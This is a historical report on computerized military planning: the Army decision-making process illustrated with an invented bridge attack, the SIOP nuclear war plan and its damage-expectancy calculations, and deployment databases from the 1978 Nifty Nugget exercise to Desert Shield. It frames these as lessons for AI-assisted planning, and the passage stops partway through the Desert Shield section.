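# Lessons from earlier computerized war planning for AI-assisted operational planning

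## What a planning staff produces, and four ways a computer can change it

Operational planning turns a political or strategic aim into a scheme for forces, time, space and supply that military units can carry out. A planning staff, the officers who prepare options and orders for a commander, does most of this work. Since about 1960 armed forces have used computers to build, fill in and test war plans, and sometimes to propose them. Since 2024 some staffs have also begun to draft plans with language models, the programs behind chatbots. In this report, "planning program" means any software that does such work, and "planner" always refers to a person.

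### From mission to order

The US Army calls its planning procedure the military decision-making process. The name dates from 1960 and the steps have not changed since 1968, according to *“Fixing” the Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)* (Smith, Sprinkle and colleagues, 2015). The Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) still describes it as the primary planning process for division staffs. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) judged that the other US services carry out much the same activities under different names.

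In an invented example, a division orders a brigade of three battalions to seize a bridge at the town of Arden by noon the next day so that the rest of the division can cross the river.

The brigade staff begins with mission analysis, in which it sets out the problem, tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes an option. The division's order states some tasks (seize the bridge) and implies others (clear the road of mines, keep the bridge intact). The staff also writes down its assumptions, such as that the enemy's reserve will stay where scouts last saw it. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), which describes all these steps, requires an assumption to be both likely to be true and necessary for planning to continue. Unstated assumptions can do more harm than stated ones that prove wrong. A commander who assumes that a battalion will arrive from the United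 States within 30 days is also assuming enough time to load, working ports and decent weather.

COA development comes next. A course of action (COA) is one candidate way to accomplish the mission, stated broadly enough to compare with others. Planners weigh the strength of the two sides, pick the operation that would directly accomplish the mission and give it forces first, using rough historical ratios such as three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack. Then they draw a sketch and write a statement of who does what, when, where and why. For Arden, one COA fits into two sentences:

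> 1st Battalion, the main effort, attacks along the north road at 0500 to seize the Arden bridge before the enemy reserve can reach it. 2nd Battalion pins down the enemy in the southern woods while 3rd Battalion follows in reserve.

To pass screening, a COA must meet five criteria. It must be feasible with the resources at hand, acceptable in cost and risk, and suitable, meaning that it solves the problem and is legal and ethical. It must also be distinguishable from the other COAs and complete from start to finish.

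In course of action (COA) analysis, which staffs call wargaming, the staff plays a COA through against expected enemy moves to find its timing, losses and weak points. The friendly side describes an action, the intelligence officer responds as the enemy, and the friendly side adjusts. A leader decides what happened, often with a calculator that converts each side's strength into estimated casualties. For a brigade, one turn covers six to eight hours of battle. The U.S. Army allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each later turn. Three COAs of three turns each would therefore take six to seven and a half hours, if the staff describes the starting positions again for each COA.

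At Arden, 1st Battalion has 18 km to cover and expects to average 6 km an hour, so it reaches the bridge at 0800. The enemy's reserve, a tank company 30 km away on the far side, sets off at 0530 when it hears of the attack. Moving at 15 km an hour, it arrives at 0730, half an hour before the battalion, so the COA fails. The staff decides to shell the enemy's road and records the turn in a synchronization matrix, a table with time across the top and types of activity down the side that shows who does what and when.

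| Turn 1, 0500–1100 | Action | Enemy reaction | Counteraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st Battalion | Starts 0500, at bridge 0800 | | No change |
| Enemy tank company | In reserve, 30 km away | Leaves 0530, at bridge 0730 | Halts under fire until 0830 |
| Artillery | Supports 2nd Battalion | | Shells enemy's road 0530–0830 |
| Supply | Refuels 1st Battalion by 0400 | | Brings extra shells to the guns by 0430 |

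The cells depend on one another. If the start slips to 0600, 1st Battalion reaches the bridge at 0900, and gunners who follow the old cell stop firing half an hour too early. The U.S. Army therefore advises staffs not to fill in the whole matrix before the session, because a change in the COA means updating every related cell, and the error compounds if someone misses one.

The staff next compares the surviving COAs in a decision matrix, scoring each against criteria the commander has approved. Adding up a COA's ranks on fuel and casualties can mislead, because a gallon of fuel can end up counting as much as a casualty. The commander picks a COA, alters one, or rejects them all and sends the staff back to COA development. Finally, the staff writes the order, in which the COA statement becomes the concept of operations and the sketch becomes the map overlay. Planners use their own judgment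 for whatever COA analysis did not cover.

The National Research Council, drawing on Jon Fallesen's 1993 review of hundreds of studies and reports, found that in practice staffs often skipped COA analysis or did it superficially. Many did not produce several options. When they did produce three, these were sometimes called the "best", the "look-alike" and the "throw-away". Fallesen did not think this was necessarily bad. Researchers such as Gary Klein regard it as the normal habit of experienced people, who take the first workable idea and look for another only if it fails.

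Staffs working by hand also leave things out. In *Planning*, Pitts (2025), a retired US Army colonel, recalls a rehearsal in Germany for a night attack in which four companies had to use the same route. When a company commander asked for the order of march at the end, the senior officers looked at each other, because the plan did not have one. A fair test of a planning program compares it with staffs like that one, rather than with what the manual prescribes.

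### Calculating, filling in and proposing

Some planning programs only do calculations, such as working out distances, fuel, or lift (the ships and aircraft a force needs to get somewhere). In the Arden example, the calculation is how long it takes to cover 18 km at 6 km an hour. A wrong result usually comes from a wrong or outdated input, which a second officer can find with a map and a pencil, at least when there are few entries.

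Other programs fill in a human idea by turning the two-sentence COA into the matrix. According to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), a US Army program called CADET expanded up to 20 broad tasks into as many as 500 detailed actions. There is no single right answer to check such a plan against. The main danger is that the plan omits something it should contain, like Pitts's order of march. A bad idea also survives the process and comes out looking thorough. Kott and colleagues, who built CADET, concede that its output depended heavily on the quality of the commander's sketch. But the planner still knows the idea's purpose and can check whether each detail serves it.

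A program that proposes the idea chooses the axis and the main effort itself. *Research in Modeling and Simulation for Command and Control* (Kaste, Bodt and colleagues, 2000) described an Army project that took COAs from one such program, ran them in a battle simulation and analyzed the results, so that software both proposed and tested the COAs. With such a program, the mistake can be in how the problem is represented. Suppose its map of Arden lacks a ford 5 km south of the bridge. None of its COAs will use the ford, a simulation on the same map will not reveal the omission, and a staff that has three well-drawn options has little reason to look for what is missing. A staff that did not come up with the idea also has no intention of its own to check it against. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice or to miss what it leaves out without adequate checking, could do the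 most damage when the program proposes the idea.

### Four yardsticks

Four of the Army's screening questions apply to a single course of action (COA), and together they come close to defining plan quality as how feasible, complete and suited to its aim a plan is. Testers can ask experts to grade plans without telling them who or what wrote each one. They can also run the plans in a simulation, which tests only the factors it models, or wait to see what happens when the plans are used. Real use gives the most convincing evidence but the least information, because each plan is tried once against one enemy, and a poor plan can still win.

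The remaining question, whether a COA is distinguishable, applies only to a set. Option diversity is how much the options differ in substance, as distinct from how many there are. Kaste and colleagues look for differences in main effort, task organization, scheme of maneuver or use of assets. Kott and colleagues have a similar list, with the use of terrain on it. A simple measure follows from lists like these. Describe each option by a few choices, here axis, main effort, timing and forces; for each pair of options take the share of choices on which they differ; then average over all pairs. For *n* options and *m* choices, with *d* as the number of choices on which a pair differs:

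D = (sum of *d*/*m* over all pairs) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

D runs from 0, when all the options are the same, to 1, when every pair differs in every respect. Suppose the Arden staff briefs three courses of action (COAs), each with a different name and sketch. COA 2 adds a smoke screen, new gun positions and an extra phase.

| | Axis | Main effort | Start | Forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA 1 | North road | 1st Battalion | 0500 | Two battalions forward, one in reserve |
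| COA 2 | North road | 1st Battalion | 0500 | Two battalions forward, one in reserve |
| COA 3 | North road | 1st Battalion | 0300 | Two battalions forward, one in reserve |

COAs 1 and 2 make the same four choices. COA 3 differs from each of them only in start time, so D = (0 + 0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 3, or about 0.17. Adding a fourth sketch that makes the same four choices as COA 1 gives the commander one more option but lowers D to about 0.13. If the staff instead replaces COA 3 with a night crossing at the southern ford, led by 2nd Battalion with all three battalions forward, D rises to 0.67.

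The number depends on which choices the staff lists, and it gives them all equal weight. If the staff had counted smoke as a choice, COA 2 would no longer look like a copy. A staff can also get a high score by including a throw-away COA, so the measure makes sense only for COAs that have already passed the other screening questions.

Rigidity is the time and effort needed to change a plan, together with the changes that the planning system does not allow at all. A staff can measure most of it by making a change, such as moving the Arden attack to 0600, and timing how long it takes until every unit has a consistent new order. It can then list the changes that nobody could make in any amount of time. A program that recalculates the matrix in seconds shortens the process only if the recalculation was the slow part, which it may not be where other headquarters have built their own plans on the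 old matrix. Rigidity also depends on preparation. The U.S. Army suggests that staffs spend a third of their time on the base plan and the rest on branches (prepared alternatives) and sequels (follow-on operations), because no battle goes according to plan.

The last measure is human understanding, meaning whether the commander and staff know why the plan was designed as it was, what it assumes and what would make it fail. A tester can take the plan away and question them. At Arden, a good question would be why the guns fire until 0830 and not 0730. Comparing several officers' answers shows whether they understand the operation the same way.

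### Plans and planning

An old argument for doing the work by hand also rests on understanding. People usually make it by quoting Dwight Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything", which the Eisenhower Library dates to a speech at the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on November 14, 1957. Eisenhower said he had heard it long ago in the Army. Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020) finds a 1950 letter in which he attributed a version about peacetime plans to "a very successful soldier". The popular variant, in which plans are "useless" and planning "indispensable", is Richard Nixon's 1962 wording, according to the quotation site WIST (2010).

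In the speech, Eisenhower described an Army staff college that had trained its students on maps of Alsace-Lorraine. Reformers thought this was silly and brought in maps of places where the Army might really fight, including Gettysburg. About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine. Eisenhower said that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so the first thing to do is to throw out the plans and start again, but people who have not been planning cannot start intelligently. Planning, he said, keeps them "steeped in the character of the problem" (quoted in Chemjobber's 2015 blog post *Quote of the day from Ike*).

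If Eisenhower was right, a planning program can produce a better plan but leave the staff less prepared. Smith and colleagues agree that the planning process fixes the mission and its possible variations in the minds of the commander and staff, so that they can adapt quickly. They still built a tool to automate parts of the process, because they thought producing data by hand takes time away from thinking. Eisenhower's argument also assumes that staffs do the work they are supposed to learn from, and Fallesen's review suggests that many did not.

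Eisenhower's aphorism is not evidence, but an experiment could test it. One group of staffs would plan a mission by hand, and a second would receive a finished plan of equal quality, so that differences between the plans don't affect the result. The experimenters would then take the plans away, change the situation (the Arden bridge is down) and compare how fast and how well each group replans. A third group, which receives the finished plan and runs its own COA analysis on it, would show whether staffs learn from inventing the option or from looking for its flaws. If all three groups did equally well, that would count against Eisenhower's claim. Officers' reports that they felt well prepared would be weak evidence.

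### How good the evidence is

Nobody appears to have run that experiment on a large scale, and the historical evidence is thin. Trials usually involved a handful of planners and a few scenarios. War plans are secret, so outsiders tend to see a program's demonstration but seldom its effect on a real plan. The people who built a program often tested it too, as with CADET. Smith and colleagues are unusually frank in admitting that they had no measurements of a staff working with and without their tool, and relied on the impression it made on anyone who saw a demonstration. They reported that it simulated and assessed a 20-minute battalion fight in under two minutes. They estimated, without a timed trial, that an experienced staff would need about an hour to set up, play and record one COA. Abandoned programs have left the least evidence. The same paper has only one sentence on two earlier rivals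 to its tool, CAPES and MPARS, and describes them as either limited in scope or far too difficult for staffs to use without technical support.

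## The computerized nuclear war plan, 1960–2003

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was the US plan for nuclear war from 1960 to 2003. The name then went out of use, but the plan continued as part of a larger one called OPLAN 8044, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*. Computers helped its planners find aim points, keep weapons from destroying each other and predict damage. People chose the plan's goals and, at least in the early years, matched most of the weapons to targets.

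Before 1960 each US commander wrote a separate atomic plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy, recounts how badly this worked. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, planned about half the strikes, and commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific planned the rest. Often several of them wanted to strike the same target. The Air Force was also in a dispute over who would control the Navy's new Polaris missile submarines. Glenn Kent, then an Air Force officer, recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that he advised the service to stop asking for the submarines and ask for a single plan instead. He proposed that a joint staff write it at SAC's headquarters in Omaha, under SAC's commander. The staff that began work there in August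 1960, under General Thomas Power, closely resembled the one Kent had proposed and had four months to produce a plan.

### Building the plan

The first plan, SIOP-62, eventually covered 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons from 112 bases. A bomber may not survive flying too close to the explosion of another bomber's weapon. The weapons form about 5.3 million pairs, and although most are too far apart to matter, someone has to identify the pairs that are close enough to be dangerous.

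Blouin and Ingelido (1960) circulated the staff's ground rules in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*. Planners had to separate strikes by enough time or distance to protect the later aircraft from blast, flash and radiation, with separate criteria for each type of aircraft and weapon. Bombers carried spare fuel so that they could speed up or wait at a common timing line. If two bombers were due to strike neighboring airfields at 0600 and 0603, and the rule required ten minutes between them, the planner would move the second to 0610. A third bomber due to fly past the second airfield at 0612, after its defenses had been destroyed, would then have to move too.

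Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes how the Omaha staff built SIOP-63, the war plan that followed SIOP-62. The staff began with an inventory of some 12,000 installations in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and kept a file of the strategically significant ones on computer tape. Planners weighed the value of each, and a computer then grouped neighboring installations into "target islands" and searched for the smallest number of aim points that would do the required damage. For SIOP-62, the staff had cut a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations and covered them with 1,060 aim points.

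Planners then assigned the weapons. A planner picked an aircraft and an aim point, studied the enemy's defenses, sketched a route and accounted for the factors that might stop the aircraft from arriving. If the calculated chance of success was too low, the planner tried to improve the flight, and if that failed, gave the aim point to another aircraft. This work ran from January to April 1962, and late additions to the target list extended it to the end of May.

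The staff put each flight on punched cards and sent the cards to the commands that owned the aircraft. The commands worked out detailed flight plans from takeoff to landing and returned the data in late May. A computer could look for conflicts in arrival times across the whole attack only after the data came back. The computer produced a strike timing sheet for every flight. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) suggests that the SIOP was essentially a stack of these sheets.

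### The damage calculation

To decide how many weapons an aim point needed, planners used damage expectancy, the probability of doing a specified amount of damage to a target. The public formula comes from GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. It multiplies the probability that a weapon arrives by the probability that it then does the damage. Written out in full:

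DE = P(survives until launch) × P(works) × P(gets through defenses) × P(destroys the target)

The last term depends on the weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst, and on the target's size, hardness and distance from the aim point. With invented values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, one weapon has a damage expectancy of 0.58. Its probability of failure is 0.42, so the probability that two independent weapons both fail is 0.42², or 0.17, and their combined damage expectancy is 0.83.

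| Weapons on one aim point | Damage expectancy | Added by the last weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58 points |
| 2 | 83% | 24 points |
| 3 | 93% | 10 points |
| 4 | 97% | 4 points |

In this example, a requirement of 75 percent takes two weapons, 90 percent takes three, 95 percent takes four and 99 percent takes six. SIOP-63's instructions required a 90 percent probability of severe damage to bomber bases, known missile sites and several other kinds of nuclear target.

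The multiplication assumes that weapons fail independently. If both weapons in the example sit at the same base, and an enemy strike would destroy both or neither, the pair reaches only 79 percent. SIOP planners knew this and assigned weapons of different types, from different bases, to the same target.

Small, cautious adjustments to the inputs also change the result considerably. Lowering each of the four values by five percentage points reduces the figure for a single weapon from 58 to 46 percent, so reaching 90 percent takes four weapons instead of three. Across a thousand aim points, that adds a thousand weapons, although no single adjustment looks unreasonable.

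The Omaha staff argued about such adjustments. SAC's representative wanted to assume that 5 percent of both missile warheads and bombs would be duds, while a working committee proposed 2.7 percent for warheads and 2 percent for bombs. SAC also wanted to assume the loss of 1 percent of aircraft for every 100 nautical miles over unknown defenses; the Atlantic and Pacific commands wanted no such deduction. Power chose 2.7 percent for warheads, 5 percent for bombs, and an aircraft loss of 1 percent per 200 miles. In a dispute about bad weather and darkness, he said it was better to err on the side of pessimism about US capability.

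Power also commanded SAC, and every pessimistic factor strengthened its case for more bombers and missiles. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy from 1962, thought the pessimism was meant to do this. In a 1980 interview that Burr quotes, he recalled that SAC's people "never seemed to be satisfied that to kill once was enough". But the committee records show that SAC's representative argued for applying no factor at all for losses before launch, which would have made its forces look better and reduced the number of weapons needed.

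The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained in 1961 that SIOP-62 would do too much damage and kill too many people. The official minimum chance of delivering a weapon to its release point was 75 percent, but the plan averaged 85 percent. President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, questioned the damage criteria and some of the computer programming. He also asked why the plan committed both the alert force and the follow-on force to the first attack, when the alert force alone would do such extensive damage.

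### What Kennedy heard in September 1961

The Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy on SIOP-62 on September 13, 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. The political scientist Scott Sagan published the declassified text in 1987. The plan's 14 options differed only in how long the forces had to prepare, and therefore in the size of the force. Option 1 launched the 1,004 bombers and missiles on alert, and Option 14 launched everything after at least 14 hours' notice. All the options had the same objective, kinds of target and countries attacked. Because each pair differs in only one of these four attributes, the size of the force, the plan scores 0.25 on the measure of option diversity introduced earlier.

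Kennedy could spare the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, apart from their air defenses. The Chiefs also conceded that the president could order the forces to leave out any category of target, such as cities, but they strongly advised against it because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". Once the order to execute had gone out, they had "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan" for different conditions.

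The Chiefs gave several reasons. Later aircraft depended on earlier ones to destroy the defenses along their routes. Most weapons held back might not survive to be used later. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, but many of these were near cities, so the Soviets might not be able to tell a limited attack from a total one. Fallout from a limited attack would still kill many millions of people. The Chiefs also did not think that more strikes on military targets would do much to reduce the Soviet reply. Finally, they expected an enemy attack to wreck communications and command posts, and they thought too many options would cause confusion under those conditions.

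The first reason and the lack of a rework mechanism resulted from how the staff built the plan. Even the commands' share of the work, turning punched cards into flight plans, took about a month in 1962. No computer of the time could have shortened that to minutes, because most of the work was done outside the computer. Leaving out a category of targets, however, required only a decision to accept gaps in the existing plan. The rest of the argument was military judgment, and most of it would have applied equally to a paper plan.

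The all-out attack was partly Eisenhower's choice. In February 1960 he approved a mix of military and urban-industrial targets, after a study concluded that a successful attack on both should let the United States prevail. Power's own preference is clearer from his approach to the next plan. In February 1961 he told the Joint Chiefs that the existing instructions would do for the following year's plan, and in July he offered to start work on that basis if new ones did not arrive by August. The representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands protested that this would repeat the first plan's defects.

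Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working in the White House, had already sketched an alternative. According to a summary memorandum, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), he proposed replacing the opening attack with a small surprise strike on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. His proposal was an outline without timing sheets, so it did not prove that U.S. forces could have carried it out.

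### More options, mostly parts of the same attack

The Kennedy administration wanted choices, and its new instructions reached Omaha at the end of October 1961. They divided the targets into three tasks: nuclear forces; other military forces outside major cities; and military forces, industry and government in the cities. SIOP-63 combined these tasks into five attack options.

| Option | Circumstances | Attack | Hold back |
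|---|---|---|---|
| I | The US strikes first, on clear warning of an attack | Nuclear forces | Forces for other military targets and cities |
| II | The US strikes first, on clear warning of an attack | Nuclear and other military forces | Forces for cities |
| III | The enemy attacks with little warning | Nuclear forces | Forces for other military targets and cities |
| IV | The enemy attacks with little warning | Nuclear and other military forces | Forces for cities |
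| V | The enemy attacks with little warning | All three tasks | Nothing |

The president could also spare individual countries or use only the alert force. Strategic Air Command counted as many as 4,000 courses of action, presumably by multiplying such choices. The staff took about eight months to prepare the plan, twice as long as for SIOP-62, because one aircraft might need a different target under each option. Its authorized strength had fallen from 302 people in January 1961 to 186, and it made up the difference by working longer hours. This is good evidence that a plan with options had already been possible with the technology of 1961.

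Still, the 4,000 were mostly parts of one large attack. Under their instructions, planners had to favor Option V when the options made conflicting demands on forces. They dealt with Option III last, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that anyone would ever use it. There were too few missiles to hold any in reserve. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, Power's deputy until January 1962, did not trust communications to survive an attack well enough for a president to choose among options.

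More choice did not mean less destruction. The planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow, according to Burr. They lowered yields and raised the height of explosions to limit fallout on friendly and neutral countries, but under some conditions the predicted doses still exceeded the official limits. The calculation excluded fallout from enemy weapons.

SIOP-63 shaped US planning until the mid-1970s. Richard Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options, meaning strikes far smaller than the main attacks. Burr dates their arrival to the late 1970s and early 1980s, after Nixon had left office in 1974. By 1991, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told the planners how many major and small options to prepare and what each should accomplish. Planners also no longer gave one missile or bomber different targets under different options. GAO based this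 description on interviews and manuals. The Pentagon did not let GAO's auditors see the policy documents or the plans, so they could not check how much the options differed.

### A planning cycle that grew longer

The SIOP took longer and longer to prepare even as computers got faster. In the 1990s the military set out to reverse this trend.

| Plan or period | Time to prepare |
|---|---|
| SIOP-62, 1960 | 4 months |
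| SIOP-63, 1961–62 | 8 months |
| About 1991 | About 18 months |
| After the first 1990s changes | 15 months |
| Goal of the 1990s program | 6 months |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first two cover the time from the instructions to the finished plan, while the later ones may include more of the work of putting the plan into force. That difference is too small to explain the whole trend. A new plan took effect every October, so with an 18-month cycle the staff had to start each plan before the previous one was in use. The staff could make minor changes to the current plan during the year, but officials told GAO that bigger changes in forces, targets or instructions had to wait for the next plan, because adding them to the current one could make it "unworkable".

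The delay came partly from the instructions, which by then included an annex of about 250 pages, and partly from old software. U.S. Strategic Command's *Operational Requirements Documents for USSTRATCOM Strategic War Planning System* (1994) traced the planning system to the 1960s and put it at about 20 million lines of code. In *J5 Warfighting Vision* (1996), a paper for an industry meeting, Lieutenant Colonel Dick Duncan called the system's architecture "redundant, inconsistent and out-dated." Duncan promised to cut planning time by 66 percent, but worried about the changeover, when planners would maintain one SIOP on the old system while building another on the new one. If the changeover went wrong, the command could not get back the staff it had already cut.

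The program replaced a mainframe with workstations and aimed to produce limited options in as little as 24 hours, according to *Strategic War Planning System (SWPS)*, part of the fiscal 1998 annual report of DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. Testers found no major problems with the missile-planning software in July 1997, and users thought it much better than the old version, but the testers criticized its complexity and error handling. A program description posted by the Federation of American Scientists reports that merging 24 databases and reorganizing the work had cut the planning cycle from 18 months to 15, with a goal of six. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2002) still called for better tools so that leaders could adapt an option or build a new one during a crisis. The Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy forty years earlier that they had no means of doing that after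 the order to execute.

### The damage that planners did not count

For decades, the last term in the damage formula covered blast but not fire. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, investigated why in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). Large nuclear weapons can start mass fires that destroy areas well beyond the reach of severe blast damage, as the bombing of Hiroshima had shown on a smaller scale. According to Atomic Archive's review of the book, American planners had settled on precision bombing before the Second World War, learned to calculate the blast needed to destroy a particular target, and kept doing so with atomic weapons.

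Eden attributes this to an "organizational frame", which Hughes, another reviewer, explains as the perspective from which an organization decides what counts as a problem and what solutions it will consider. Planners who had a "blast frame" collected data on blast and built models of it. Each new model made blast easier to calculate relative to fire.

Leaving out fire can greatly change the number of weapons a planner assigns. In an example that keeps the earlier values for surviving, working and getting through, blast alone destroys a target with a probability of 0.6, while blast and fire together destroy it with a probability of 0.9. A planner who needs a 90 percent chance of destroying the target will assign five weapons when counting only blast and three when counting both. In a review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*, Bakich similarly concludes from the book that the government bought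 far more weapons than its own requirements called for and underestimated the damage they would do.

The main objection is that nobody could predict fire well enough to plan with it. Fire depends on the weather and the available fuel, whereas blast follows fairly regular rules. Physics Today's review of *Whole World on Fire* says that no reliable calculations of mass fire existed until the 1980s, and finds no sign that anyone hid the problem. It also disputes the burst heights in the calculations that Eden made with the physicist Theodore Postol, arguing that an Air Force planner would have picked heights that maximized blast, even though that slightly reduced the heat.

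This defense of the early planners is fair up to a point, because a planner who must guarantee damage has good reason to count only effects that are sure to occur. But leaving fire out treats its damage as zero, and people inside the system knew at the time that this was wrong. In 1961, the Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands asked for fire and radiation to count toward damage, and said that the plan would then need fewer weapons. A cautious estimate of how many people an attack would kill also has to include fire, because leaving it out makes the number too low.

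It is hard to tell whether a different organization would have done better. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden concedes that she did no archival research on Britain and got only murky answers from a few retired Russian generals.

### How well leaders understood the plan

In a magazine article of March 1962, the journalist Stewart Alsop quoted Kennedy as saying that what you need is "control, flexibility, a choice". That January, Kennedy had asked the Joint Chiefs what the SIOP would do to Poland. Lemnitzer's answer to Kennedy was still secret when Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) appeared, but the article reports an estimate of 2.3 million Polish dead, alongside 104 million Chinese. After another briefing on nuclear war, Kennedy told Secretary of State Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race". The National Security Archive's *Studies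 by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* says this may have been a briefing by a group that studied the likely results of nuclear war. The remark shows that Kennedy grasped the scale, but not whether he understood the assumptions.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said years later that in a crisis it would have been possible to "cut back on the strike options" to keep an attack to the right size. The planners who wrote those options were much less confident and warned that the communications needed to direct a selective attack would probably fail.

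Senior officers, including some who had helped write the plan, also disagreed about it. When Kistiakowsky, the science adviser, criticized SIOP-62 in a report, Power replied that the report reflected "a lack of complete familiarization" with the staff's procedures. But the Atlantic commander's representative in Omaha, who worked with those procedures, largely agreed with Kistiakowsky.

The staff tried to learn how the plan might play out. In December 1960 Power ordered a war game of SIOP-62, partly to educate the planners. Opposing teams played the game by hand, and a separate computer simulation was run. In August 1961 the Navy circulated results from its own simulation, in which civilian contractors had taken part. Power complained of a possible breach of secrecy, stopped the hand games and had their records destroyed. The computer study continued in reduced form and concluded that enemy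 attack would be the biggest cause of losses before launch, and that keeping more forces on alert would deliver more weapons.

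## Deployment databases, from the 1978 mobilization exercise to Iraq in 2003

The SIOP's bombers and missiles could attack from their bases, but in a conventional war most American forces have to travel before they can fight. Planners work out which forces travel when, and on what transport, and record the plan in a deployment database, which the US calls time-phased force and deployment data (TPFDD). It lists units and cargo with their origins, destinations and dates. People choose the units and when they should arrive, and programs fill in typical cargo figures and test whether the available ships and aircraft can carry everything in time.

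### One line, and thousands of others

Each line of a deployment database describes one movement, usually of a single unit. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992) list the fields in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*. The fields include the unit's name and type, its number of passengers and its tons of cargo, with separate figures for oversized cargo and for cargo that cannot go by air. The rest of the line gives the unit's itinerary: the origin and the date the unit is ready to load, the port of departure, the port of arrival with an earliest and a latest arrival date, and the final destination with a required delivery date. Dates count from C-day, the day the first movements begin, so C+5 means five days after C-day. A large database has about 40,000 lines.

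*Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield* (Stucker and Kameny, 1993), a RAND study for the Army, explains how staffs filled in and tested these lines. Planners first listed the types of unit they needed, added supplies and replacement troops, and then substituted real units for the types. They simulated moving the whole list with the ships and aircraft that the Joint Chiefs had assigned to the plan, to find out what would arrive late and why. Then they changed the list or the dates and ran the simulation again. Finally, US Transportation Command, which runs military transport, repeated the test with more detailed models that included congestion at ports. A list that passed was called "transportationally feasible". Preparing a full war plan this way typically took a year and a half or more.

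In an invented example, four units fly to the same airfield, which receives 400 tons a day from C+3 onward. The simulation loads them in order of due date.

| Unit | Tons | Due | Arrives | Arrives if the hospital is due C+5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry battalion | 800 | C+4 | C+4 | C+4 |
| Air-defense battery | 600 | C+5 | C+6 | C+7 |
| Truck company | 400 | C+6 | C+7 | C+8 |
| Field hospital | 600 | C+8 | C+8 | C+6 |

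The plan calls for 1,400 tons on the ground by C+5, but the aircraft can deliver only 1,200. The 200-ton shortfall makes both the battery and the trucks a day late, although total capacity through C+8 equals the total cargo. Sending the trucks by sea would not help the battery, which is due before them. An extra 200 tons of airlift on C+5 would put both units back on time.

Now the commander asks for the hospital on C+5 instead of C+8, and the planner loads it ahead of the battery. The hospital still arrives a day after its new date, and the battery and the trucks are each delayed another day, though nobody edited their lines. Trains to the departure airfield must also run on different days, and any unit relying on the trucks waits at the airfield without them.

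The fields record the date but not the reason for it. If the first planner chose C+8 because the hospital's surgeons were reservists who needed a week to report, a successor who sees only C+8 may think it is safe to change.

### Nifty Nugget, 1978

In October 1978, 24 military commands and 30 civilian agencies spent 21 days rehearsing the reinforcement of Europe. The exercise, Nifty Nugget, was run on paper and computers, and no troops or supplies moved. The plan was to send some 400,000 people, 350,000 tons of ammunition, and much else. According to Air Force Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* (1983), much of it never arrived, and the United States lost the simulated war.

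The computers belonged to the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS). In the 1960s, WWMCCS was a loose federation of 158 different computer systems at 81 locations (GAO 1979). By 1973 the Pentagon had put standard Honeywell machines at 35 sites. Stucker and Kameny report that during Nifty Nugget the computers and the links between them became overloaded and could not do the work in time.

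The 1978 exercise would have failed even with better computers. Several regional plans had to run at once, and together they required far more aircraft than existed. A plan can pass its feasibility test and still fail in this way, because the test counts only the lift assigned to that plan and does not check whether another region is relying on the same aircraft. The three agencies that ran air, sea and land transport also coordinated poorly. In the scenario, nearly a million American civilians left Europe in a rush and landed at US bases that were already struggling. To fly all the outsize equipment, the Air Force would have needed perhaps ten times its 77 C-5 transports. A faster program could have shown sooner that the plans relied on the same aircraft, but someone would still have had to decide which region went without them.

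Even the computer trouble had an organizational cause. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1979) found the computers' management so fragmented that nobody had a complete overview of the program. The Pentagon had recognized the problems in 1966, and the system GAO criticized was meant to solve them.

The Joint Chiefs responded in 1979 by creating the Joint Deployment Agency, which built a system to match units heading for ports with flights and sailings. The next exercise, Proud Spirit, took place in November 1980. During a rush, a WWMCCS computer set aside commanders' questions about their units, and technicians needed 12 hours to retrieve the information. After a 1982 exercise went much better, a Reagan administration official told the magazine that the coordination problems of Nifty Nugget and Proud Spirit "are behind us now".

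### No finished list: Desert Shield, 1990

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, was rewriting its plan for the defense of Saudi Arabia. It had scheduled the conferences on its deployment database for November 1990 and February 1991, and expected a final deployment plan in April 1991. A recent exercise had tested parts of the new plan, but the game apparently began about 30 days after the start of deployment (C-day), when much of the force would already have arrived.

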